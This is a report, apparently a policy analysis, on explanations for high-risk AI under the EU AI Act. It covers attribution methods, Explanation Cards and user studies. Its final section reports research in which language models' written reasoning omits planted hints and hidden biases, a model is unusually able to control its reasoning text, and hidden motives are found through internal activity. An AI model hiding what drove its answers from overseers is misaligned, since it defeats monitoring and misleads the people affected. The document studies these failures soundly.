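An attribution is "recourse sensitive" if, for anyone who can make a change that would improve their result enough, it points towards such a change. It is robust if it never jumps when the inputs change slightly. A theorem shows that for any reasonable way of measuring the improvement, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

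Suppose the bank's software approves a certain loan for terms of up to 24 months, because the bank gets its money back quickly, and for terms of 60 months or more, because the instalments are small. It refuses any term in between. Applicants can change the term they asked for by up to 20 months.

- At 39 months, an applicant can get the loan only by shortening the term, since 60 months is too far away.
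- At 45 months, she can get it only by lengthening the term.
- From 40 to 44 months, she can do either.

If the advice changes gradually from "shorten" to "lengthen" between 40 and 44 months, at some point it has to be "no change", which is useless to an applicant who could have got the loan.

Fokkema and colleagues also found examples with profile pictures, using a model that accepts a picture if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected picture, the heat maps from LIME, SHAP and gradient methods were all flat, although darkening the background would have been enough to get it accepted.

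Linear models avoid this conflict, as does any continuous model that approves every application "between" two approved ones. The software in the example fails this condition because it approves 24 and 60 months but refuses 42. Fokkema and colleagues expect most non-trivial models to have problem cases of this kind.

Counterfactuals always provide recourse when it exists, so they can change abruptly when the input changes slightly. Fokkema and colleagues would give priority to recourse and suggest listing several options, such as "shorten the term to 24 months or lengthen it to 60". A standard that required both stability and useful advice would need to allow such lists. Otherwise, some vendors would be unable to meet both requirements and might give stable advice that helps nobody.

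### Methods disagree, and the provider chooses

The vendor's choice of explanation method determines many of the reasons that people will see. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use these methods. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against refusal in another.

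Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One of their measures is the share of top inputs that two methods have in common. If one method's top three inputs are missed payments, job length and debt, and another's are missed payments, debt and income, they agree on two out of three. A stricter measure counts an input only if both methods rank it in the same position, so these two would agree only on missed payments.

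The methods disagreed more on the German credit data, which has 20 inputs, than on the COMPAS data, which has seven. For news articles, where each word is an input, the stricter measure of agreement was below 10% for most pairs of methods. For images divided into patches, however, LIME and SHAP ranked the patches almost identically. Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with these methods and asked which they would trust. In 86% of the answers, they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

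When explanation methods disagree, someone has to choose between them, although the disagreement does not prove that any of them is wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. This could make explanations less confusing for users, but two methods that agree can both be misleading.

The choice matters most when the person who explains a decision and the person who receives the explanation have opposing interests. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that a bank has little reason to give a refused applicant information that she could use against it. They identify several ways in which it could choose a convenient explanation without stating anything false:

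- **The method.** Four methods gave clearly different reasons for the same prediction by the same model.
- **The settings.** On the German credit data, more than 100 different counterfactuals existed for each person, so a bank could show whichever was least embarrassing.
- **The model.** In a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions but could have different SHAP values even where they agreed.
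- **The comparison group.** In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the group used for comparison moved almost the entire SHAP attribution from one input to another.

The choice of comparison group is especially troubling in discrimination cases. If a bank compared women only with other women, sex would never appear in a SHAP explanation, because SHAP assigns zero contribution to any input that is the same for everyone being compared.

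Bordt and colleagues conclude that an authority should ignore the provider's explanations and test the software itself, for example by comparing its decisions for men and women. This is a good way to find discrimination, but it is less help to the woman whose payments were wrongly recorded as missed, because she cannot run the software and needs to know what it did with her data. They also wrote before legislators added Article 86 to the Act, so the bank may now have to explain its decision whatever an authority finds.

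A standard could limit the provider's freedom by requiring it to fix the method, settings and comparison group before launch and record them in the technical file, though the provider would still choose the model. Günther and colleagues cite 2024 research in which developers built models whose explanations always look harmless, and other work from that year finding that explanations are hard to audit afterwards. They also cite a 2026 paper showing that post-hoc explanations are not enough to contest a decision.

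The informativeness theorems don't contradict the compliance scores of Sovrano and colleagues, who gave SHAP 5 out of 5 for naming all the inputs that influenced an output and no others. That score covers only the output being explained, and the theorems concern what a reader can infer about other outputs, so SHAP could deserve its 5 and still leave the loan officer with no reliable knowledge of the model's outputs for similar applicants.

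SHAP's 4 out of 5 for stability is harder to defend as a general mark. SHAP values add up to the difference between a score and the average, so they cannot all be steady where the model's scores change sharply. Its 4 for resistance to manipulation also seems too high if the provider can choose the comparison group. Most of these results depend on the model being explained, which a mark for the method alone cannot reflect.

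### Explanation Cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, by Günther and several of the same researchers (revised October 2026), proposes a practical response. Providers would test how far each explanation holds and print the result beside it in plain language. They would then be responsible for stating which conclusions the explanation justifies, instead of expecting readers to know.

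Applicants who receive counterfactual explanations tend to assume that doing more than the advice asks would also work, that the advice will still hold if their circumstances change slightly, and that similar applicants would get similar advice. The proposal for counterfactuals starts from these three assumptions, all of which a complex model can violate.

The card therefore reports a region of stability. This is a set of lower and upper limits, one pair for each input, within which every application succeeds:

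f(x) ≥ t whenever l < x < u

Here f(x) is the score, t is the approval threshold, and l and u are the limits. Some limits can be infinite, so the input can rise or fall freely. The researchers prove that a counterfactual with such a region is informative even if the reader knows only that the model is continuous. Without a region of stability around either the counterfactual or the applicant's present data, the counterfactual is not informative. Knowing only that "more is better" for one input is not enough to make it so.

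Their example uses a decision tree trained on old German credit data, with amounts in Deutschmarks. The software refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the counterfactual is to open a savings account with 100 marks. To find the region, the provider follows the improved application through the tree. Every question on the way sets a limit, and everyone within those limits ends up at the same approval. From the finished card, the applicant learns that:

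- The advice holds as long as her savings are above 100 marks and she does not open a checking account.
- Her housing and any other loans make no difference.
- Other changes, such as a new job or more dependants, could lead to another refusal.
- Applicants under 26.5 who also have no checking account and less than 100 marks in savings get the same advice.

The condition about the checking account is strange, and a bank might be reluctant to print it, but the card is better for including it because the bare counterfactual would have hidden it. The card also shows that age may matter, but not clearly enough. The advice has no age condition, while the statement about similar applicants covers only those up to age 26.5, so a 26-year-old could not tell whether the advice would still apply after her next birthday.

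Finding the region is harder with the vendor's 400 trees. The vendor could use the limits within which no tree changes its result, but that region might be tiny. It could also try wider limits and add up the lowest result each tree can produce within them. If that total reaches the threshold, every applicant in the region gets the loan. If the vendor can only find a region where her monthly income has to stay between €2,499 and €2,501, she can at least see from the card that the advice is worthless.

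### A card for a doctor

The researchers' second example is a model that predicts heart disease. For a 43-year-old patient, the SHAP value for age is −0.22, so his age lowers the predicted risk. His doctor might also look at a plot of the SHAP values for age across many patients, which in this example are mostly negative around 43 and reach about zero at 53. The plot does not guarantee that the model would give this patient a higher risk if he were ten years older.

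That conclusion holds if the model is additive, because each SHAP value then depends only on its own input. In other models, a change in age can also change the SHAP values of other inputs, because the effect of chest pain during exercise, for example, might depend on the patient's age. The plot for age leaves out those changes, so it can rise while the predicted risk falls.

The provider can check whether the model is approximately additive among similar patients. It takes patients of the same age and measures how much their SHAP values for age still vary, then does the same for every other input. If the average variance is at most ε for each of d inputs, some additive model matches the real one in that region with

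mean squared error ≤ d²ε

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.02 for every input, so ε is 0.0004. With three inputs, the typical error is at most 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. With 300 inputs, the bound is 6, which guarantees nothing if scores run from 0 to 1. The real error may be much smaller, and the provider can measure it by fitting an additive model to the SHAP values.

The card first gives the patient's score and describes the region, which covers the 50 most similar patients. In the full example, these are men aged 29 to 62 with resting blood pressure between 112 and 160. For each input, a plot then shows these patients' SHAP values, with a line through them and a dotted line on either side. For age, the software draws the dotted lines by varying each patient's age, keeping everything else fixed, and recording the smallest and largest changes in the prediction. If the dotted lines are close together,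 the doctor can use the plot as a rough guide to how the prediction changes with age.

For another patient, the card shows that the plot is useless. His neighbours' SHAP values rise steadily with age, but his predicted risk falls if the software increases only his age. The dotted lines are far apart, a sign that the doctor should not draw conclusions about age from the plot. Both cards come from the same model and explanation method, so a provider could not have covered this case with a single general warning in its instructions for use.

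### Would the cards work?

The cards' greatest advantage is that other people can check them. If a card states that every application within certain limits succeeds, an authority can run a few thousand such applications and look for a refusal. The cards also answer part of the objection from Bordt and colleagues, because a bank that prints a convenient but fragile counterfactual would also have to print the counterfactual's narrow limits.

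The bank could still choose which counterfactual to put on the card, and the SHAP card leaves the provider further choices. The example uses 50 neighbours, but the method does not require that number, and an age range of 29 to 62 is broad for a group of "similar" patients. The dotted lines cover only the 50 patients tested, not everyone who might fall within the region, and no rule defines when the lines are too far apart. Unless a standard settled these points, providers could adjust them until the card looked reassuring.

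No single card suits every method and purpose. The vendor would need one design for the loan officer and another for the applicant, and the SHAP card is technical even for a doctor. Once someone has designed a template, software can fill in the text. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* presents only two designs in detail and leaves user tests to future research. It cites earlier evidence that people more easily understand counterfactuals that describe a range of values. This is encouraging for the explanation card in the credit example but is of little use in judging the SHAP plots.

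Other kinds of card cannot take their place, because neither model cards nor saliency cards would tell the applicant whether the advice in her letter will still hold if her income changes. A model card describes the model as a whole, so it gives every applicant the same information. Saliency cards, proposed in 2023, describe and compare methods that produce heat maps for images, so they could help a developer choose a method.

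The proposed cards also omit something that matters in the loan case, which is how long the advice will last. The software counts missed payments from the past 24 months. Suppose the applicant's older missed payment drops out of that period in March, but the vendor retrains the model in January. An honest card might read:

> Your score was 550, and we normally lend at 580 or above. With one missed payment instead of two, you would have scored 585. This is true as long as your income stays above €1,900 a month and your debts stay below €12,000, but it may not be if you change jobs. Your older missed payment will stop counting in March, but our software will change in January, and we cannot promise that the new version will give the same result. We suggest asking us for a new score before you rely on this advice.

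## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Nobody has yet tested whether an Explanation Card changes what a loan officer or an applicant does, but researchers have run many experiments with other explanations. An explanation should help the officer accept correct scores and reject wrong ones, which is the purpose of human oversight under Article 14. It should also help the applicant understand a refusal well enough to contest it or apply successfully next time.

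### What an explanation adds to a prediction

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people made either-or decisions. People who saw an AI prediction with an explanation outperformed those who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed those who saw the prediction alone by only 0.09. If loan officers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an advantage of 0.09 would be less than one point.

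The true advantage may be even smaller. It was 0.05 in the 17 studies with a low risk of bias, which could be due to chance, compared with 0.28 in the four studies with a high risk. The advantage was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences were not statistically significant, so prescribing one type of explanation in a standard would not solve the problem.

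Average accuracy can also stay the same while oversight gets worse. Suppose the software is right about 80 applications and wrong about 20. Without explanations, an officer accepts 72 of the correct results and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, so she decides 82 cases correctly. With explanations, she trusts the software more, accepting 76 correct results and rejecting only 6 wrong ones. She still decides 82 cases correctly, but she catches four fewer of the software's mistakes.

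### Do overseers notice when the model is wrong?

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in a randomised study published in 2023. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. They assessed two cases alone and six with an AI model's prediction. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the model.

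Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points they gained or lost with the AI.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two points of the loss caused by the biased models, a difference that could be due to chance. Even the most favourable estimate consistent with the data, 7.2 points, would not have made up the loss. The maps did show signs of the bias, highlighting bones instead of lungs when the model was responding to age, but many clinicians may not have known what to look for. The trade publication Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67% were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased.

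Other medical studies had similar results, with one weak exception. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant, even though the neurosurgeons used it last, when they had had the most practice. The exception is *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of software that suggests genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. Users' confidence in wrong predictions fell slightly more with explanations than with predictions alone, but the estimates were too imprecise to rely on.

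Explanations can also make discrimination harder to see. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted whether law candidates would pass the bar exam. It predicted failure for every Black man and success for everyone else. One group saw the candidate's profile, the prediction and where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those plus charts of the candidate's data and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was correct but didn't reveal how the model worked.

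Nobody fully worked out what the model was doing. The group with the most information agreed with 82.6% of the model's predictions, compared with 69.5% in the other groups, and was more likely to follow the model when it was wrong. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem involving race or gender, a larger share than in either other group.

The researchers deliberately left out the scores that would have shown that the model used only race and gender. A faithful list of reasons might have worked better. But a vendor that filled its screen with true but irrelevant details could leave loan officers more confident in a discriminatory system than if it had told them almost nothing.

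### Why explanations fail to expose mistakes

Part of the problem is that people find detail persuasive in itself. Correll and colleagues cite research on a "halo effect", in which people judge a model by the quality of its explanation, and on explanations that persuade people despite containing no useful information. A list of four reasons beside a credit score may reassure the officer even if she hasn't read it.

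Checking an explanation also takes work. Haag draws on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people decide better when information comes in a form that suits the task. If an officer wants to know whether a score is right but gets a counterfactual, the officer has to imagine a different applicant and then work out what that implies about this one. In an investment experiment that Haag cites, explanations also changed how much weight people gave to different information, and sometimes made their decisions worse.

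Many explanations also give readers information they weren't looking for. A doctor looking at a heat map, for instance, wants to know whether the patient has pneumonia, but the map shows which parts of the image influenced the model. Understanding a model may not even help people spot its errors. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people who saw the overall importance of each input became better at predicting what a model would do but worse at detecting its mistakes.

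### When explanations have helped

Explanations may help more when people also get feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed 74 studies that compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people also learned the right answer after each case, the two together did better by 0.30 standard deviations, though the data are also consistent with no benefit.

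This evidence is tentative because only ten of the studies gave feedback, and none assigned it at random. The idea is still plausible because people who learn the outcomes can find out which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. Loan officers seldom learn the outcomes soon enough, because a default may come many months after the decision. A bank could instead train its officers on old loans with known outcomes, showing them the software's score and reasons first and then whether the borrower repaid.

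Explanations may also help people judge when to rely on themselves. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which domain experts could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who had first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic judged their own ability more accurately, and delegated more often and more effectively. This gives banks a reason to explain the model when they train staff, as well as beside each score.

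Local explanations seem to work better than global ones for spotting unfairness. In *Explaining Models* (2019), people given local explanations distinguished more sharply between cases that a model's bias had affected and cases it had not. But when bias works through a proxy, such as a postcode that correlates with ethnicity, people may need to be told about it. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), adding an explanation did not significantly change confidence ratings when a model used a proxy. Among people who received explanations, the ratings fell when the researchers also disclosed that the model was biased. A vendor that knows its software scores young applicants less accurately should therefore say so, as Article 13 requires where appropriate, rather than expect officers to infer it from lists of reasons.

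### What applicants can do with an explanation

VanNostrand and colleagues showed 252 American adults loan refusals with counterfactual explanations. Some people saw single values, such as an income of $854. Others saw ranges, such as an income between $412 and $1,013, within which approval was guaranteed if every other input was also in its range. Participants then answered twelve questions about which change would get a loan approved, whether a new application would succeed, and which input could most easily turn an approval back into a refusal.

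People shown ranges got 9.24 answers right on average, and people shown single values got 5.46. The test favoured ranges, because a single value does not show how far an input can move before the result changes. But applicants whose income varies from month to month need that information, so the result supports the ranges on Explanation Cards. The study had no group without explanations, so it did not measure how much the single values helped.

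Participants did not always accept advice they understood. Sixty-nine were confused about why the software had chosen particular values, such as when it suggested borrowing more. They wanted a justification of the bank's rule, which a counterfactual does not provide. Participants who saw ranges also trusted the software more, although the software was the same.

Whether explanations help people change a decision is a separate question. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) asked participants to act as career counsellors for students whom an algorithm had rejected for internships. Participants chose extra courses to help each student reapply successfully and soon. The algorithm did not account for the course timetable. Following its explanation took two semesters in some cases, and three in others where a two-semester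 route existed.

The first experiment compared a counterfactual with a plain list of the most important skills, and the second compared the list with a bar chart of how much each skill mattered. Each experiment had about 100 participants.

| Experiment | Explanation | Successful reapplications | Semesters, timetable suits the advice | Semesters, timetable does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
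| 1 | Plain list | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Plain list | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |

Success rates did not differ significantly in either experiment. But when the counterfactual conflicted with the timetable, most people followed it anyway and lost almost a semester. In a third experiment, offering two counterfactuals raised the success rate to 88.1%, compared with 72.3% for the plain list, though people still took longer when neither suited the timetable. A refused borrower has constraints that aren't recorded in her bank's software, such as childcare that stops her from working more hours. Several options would serve her better than one, and she should also see which inputs mattered most.

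Neither study tested whether explanations help people contest a decision, which is the main reason the law gives for requiring them. Upadhyay and colleagues assume that the applicant has to change and the algorithm does not. That assumption is false for the woman whose previous bank wrongly recorded two missed payments. Even a good counterfactual could hurt her if she responded by trying to improve her record instead of correcting it. A simple, direct test would be to give people refusal letters based on their own data with one figure falsified, vary the explanation, and count how many ask for a correction.

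### From the laboratory to the bank

Random assignment lets these experiments show that an explanation caused a change in behaviour, but they can't show how large the change would be in a bank or hospital. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study has one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Participants recruited online have little at stake; for example, someone playing a career counsellor has not actually lost an internship. In Jabbour's study, half the AI-assisted cases came from biased models, whereas an officer might see one serious mistake in several hundred applications and stop looking for mistakes.

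These differences could make failures either more or less common in practice than in the laboratory. Loan officers know their work better than online participants and answer for their decisions. But they also have less time for each file and more reason to fear blame for overriding the software. Laboratory results are therefore better evidence that a particular failure can happen than of how often it will.

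Evidence from systems in everyday use is scarce. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of the studies it reviewed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and those eight ranged from surveys to prospective deployments. Most research on explanation methods involves no users. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) cites a paper titled "Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans".

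Banks could fill some of this gap themselves. A bank could show explanations to a random half of its officers and use its logs to compare how often each group overrides the score. Because an officer can override a correct score, the bank would also need cases where it knew the right answer, such as applications in which an auditor had already found errors.

### Should a standard test the explanation or its effect?

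Testing the explanation itself is easier, because the result doesn't depend on whose staff took part. Some such test is necessary in any case, because a false explanation misleads the applicant even if it makes officers more careful. But accuracy is not enough for oversight. The heat maps in Jabbour's study gave a real clue and still failed to protect patients, and everything Correll's participants saw was true.

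A standard should not accept users' opinions as evidence that explanations help them, even though asking for opinions is the easiest test. Correll's participants were most satisfied with the explanations that misled them most. In the first internship experiment, 74% preferred the counterfactual, although it was no more successful than the plain list and often slower.

Measuring decisions is harder. To detect an advantage as small as Haag's 0.09 by the usual statistical standards, a vendor would need about 1,900 officers in each group, which is unrealistic. A test could instead measure whether officers catch errors, which is the purpose of oversight, by planting one wrong score among each officer's cases. If half the officers caught it without an explanation and only 30% caught it with one, fewer than 100 officers in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

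This would also answer part of the objection that a standard should regulate the product, not the bank's staff. If the vendor randomly assigns officers to use the same screen with or without the explanation, differences in their skill largely cancel out, so the comparison measures the effect of the explanation. The standard would still have to specify who takes part and what kinds of mistake to plant. Such a requirement would fit under the existing heading for testing automation bias in the draft on human oversight.

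The vendor could check the accuracy of its explanations automatically after each January's retraining, and repeat the test with officers only when it changed the screen or the type of explanation. To test the refusal letter, the vendor could add a missed payment that never happened to the template, give it to a few dozen lay readers, and count how many noticed that they should ask the bank to correct it.

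## Can systems built on language models explain their own outputs?

The loan software scores a fixed list of inputs, so its vendor can estimate how much each one mattered. Large language models, which are trained on text to produce more text, have no such list. Suppose a vendor uses one to build a recruitment tool that reads an application and recommends an interview or a rejection, with a paragraph of reasons. SHAP and LIME could treat every word of the CV as an input, but a word's effect depends on the words around it, and deleting words at random produces unrealistic CVs. When the output is a paragraph, there is also no single number to divide among the inputs.

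A recruiter can ask the tool why it rejected someone and get a fluent answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) warns that such an answer can be plausible without reflecting what determined the output. The table lists possible sources of explanations for a language model's outputs.

| Source | What would make it faithful | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
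| A reason written after the answer | It names the factors the answer depended on | Check whether it helps an observer predict the model's answers in similar cases |
| Reasoning text written before the answer | It records what influenced the answer | Plant a hint and check whether the text acknowledges it, or corrupt the text and see whether the answer changes |
| Analysis of the model's internal activity | It identifies the activity that produced the answer | Check whether it predicts the effect of changing the input, or alter the activity and see whether the answer changes |

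### General-purpose models in high-risk systems

The recruitment tool falls under Annex III, and its vendor is the provider even though another company developed the model inside it.

The Act's high-risk rules can also affect the model's developer. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its instructions, documentation and marketing do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as saying that an employer that ranks applicants with an ordinary chatbot defines the system's intended purpose, so the employer may take on a provider's obligations. Developers therefore have a good reason to rule out recruitment in their terms of use.

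Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. The documentation must include the model's tasks, architecture and training data, but it need not cover the faithfulness of the model's explanations, so the vendor has to negotiate for that in its written agreement with the developer. The vendor needs a fixed version of the model or notice of changes, because a test result applies only to the version tested. It also needs the full reasoning text, not an edited summary, and the developer's own faithfulness results. To study internal activity, the vendor needs access to the numbers inside the model, which it can get without the developer's help only if the model is "open-weight", meaning anyone can download and run it.

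### Reasons written after the answer

The most favourable evidence for these reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of people and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether an employee would soon leave. Other models then predicted the answer for a similar person who differed in at most two details, first without the original explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

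gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. The models' actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so their explanations carried information. But explanations from a different model that had given the same answer worked almost as well. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves. But most of the benefit seems to come from knowing what reasons usually go with such an answer.

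Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predicting model got the next case wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against active intervention. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

Mayne and colleagues warn that an average gain may not be enough assurance where safety is critical. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation can influence the decision, and that a single run is not definitive because a model's outputs vary. The recruitment vendor would have to test the tool while asking it for reasons, and run each test several times.

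### Reasoning text written before the answer

Many newer models write out their reasoning, often at length, before they answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether this text reveals what influenced the answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, did so in 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so long reasoning is not a sign that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

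Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Each model answered once without a hint and again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. Hints in the text made models switch to that answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also varied by hint.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
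|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed it was right | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gave it as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected it | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained it from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints and a different judge. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a score of 59% in a third test, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model that did not reason at length. A vendor that quoted one of these figures without describing the test would mislead its customers.

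Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Newer research suggests that reasoning text is least reliable in the conditions where a recruitment tool would work. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models clues to a user's preferences, such as political views. When the models tailored their answers to these clues, all 15 mentioned doing so in their reasoning less often if the clue came from a software tool than if it was in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. The models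 also mentioned the tailoring less often when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. A recruitment tool that searches a manager's old emails could pick up the manager's preferences in the same way.

More capable models may not solve the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the best models the company has tested at controlling what its reasoning text contains. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

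Hint tests check only whether the model's written reasoning mentions an influence. Researchers also test whether the answer depends on that reasoning by cutting it short, removing steps or, as in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), inserting errors. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the written reasoning. But even when the answer does depend on it, the reasoning can leave out other influences, such as an applicant's sex.

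### What the reasoning leaves out in hiring and lending

Planted hints are artificial, so tests on realistic decisions are more useful to the vendor. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested models on real CVs, changing only the name to suggest a different race or sex. The models were told not to discriminate, and they showed minimal bias until realistic details were added, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

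*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for such influences. The software proposes factors that might affect a decision, creates pairs of applications that differ in one factor, and compares the decisions. It reports a factor if the difference is statistically significant and the model's reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. Across seven models, most of the effects reported in hiring were between 3 and 5 percentage points. They again favoured women and minorities, and one model also preferred Spanish speakers for a job that did not require Spanish.

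The same software found that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. In one pair, its reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle for one applicant but as outweighed by good credit for the other. This bias would defeat the purpose of an explanation, because each explanation would look reasonable to the person who received it and neither mentioned religion.

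The method can miss factors that nobody thinks to test, and a change meant to signal one characteristic may signal others too. But when Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to apply a secret bias, their software detected it in 85% of the tests. The recruitment vendor could run the same kind of check before each release.

### Reading the model's internal activity

A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, between reading a CV and writing an answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a way to turn them into text. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

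Investigators have used the method to find things that models did not write down. When a model had been given a hidden motive, they discovered it 12% to 15% of the time with the method and less than 3% of the time without it. But the descriptions sometimes include phrases that were never in the text, and producing them takes a lot of computation. Anthropic looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm them by other means before relying on them.

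An accurate reconstruction also does not show that the activity caused the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this method and two others could help an AI system predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one case, a model misdescribed some code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading variables. None of the three methods made the system's predictions better than those it could make from the conversation alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. For the recruitment tool, a description might mention both the applicant's ethnicity and the rejection without showing whether they were connected.

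Changing a model's activations gives stronger evidence than describing them. Karvonen and Marks measured how activations differed on average between groups, then moved each activation to the midpoint along that difference. In the four open-weight models they tested, this usually reduced the gap in interview rates to under 1 percentage point, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. A vendor could use this method to reduce bias, but not to show a rejected candidate what had decided their case.

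### Do some groups get worse explanations?

Explanations can also differ unfairly between people who receive the same decision. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) tested five models on 80 scenarios from hiring, medicine, credit and law. The models were Qwen3 32B, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Each scenario included a decision, which the model had to justify separately for two people who differed only in a characteristic such as sex, race, age or religion, usually signalled by a name. This produced 400 pairs of explanations.

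Veldanda compared them on eight measures: length, number of distinct reasons, emotional tone, hedging, reading level, vocabulary variety, technical terms, and how much the text changed when the model had to justify the opposite decision. All eight showed statistically significant differences, with effect sizes from 0.46 to 0.86 standard deviations. The average gap in length was 74 words for Qwen3 and 12.6 for LLaMA.

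Those headline results are weaker than they look because they don't show which person got the longer or more cautious text. Almost any two texts differ a little, and the study had no pairs from the same group to show how much variation is normal. The signed differences are better evidence of unequal treatment because they show the direction of each difference.

| Comparison | Difference in words | Difference in distinct reasons |
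|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | +17.3 (significant) | +1.25 (significant) |
| Racial minorities compared with White people | −2.2 | +0.44 |
| Older compared with younger people | −2.6 | −0.31 |
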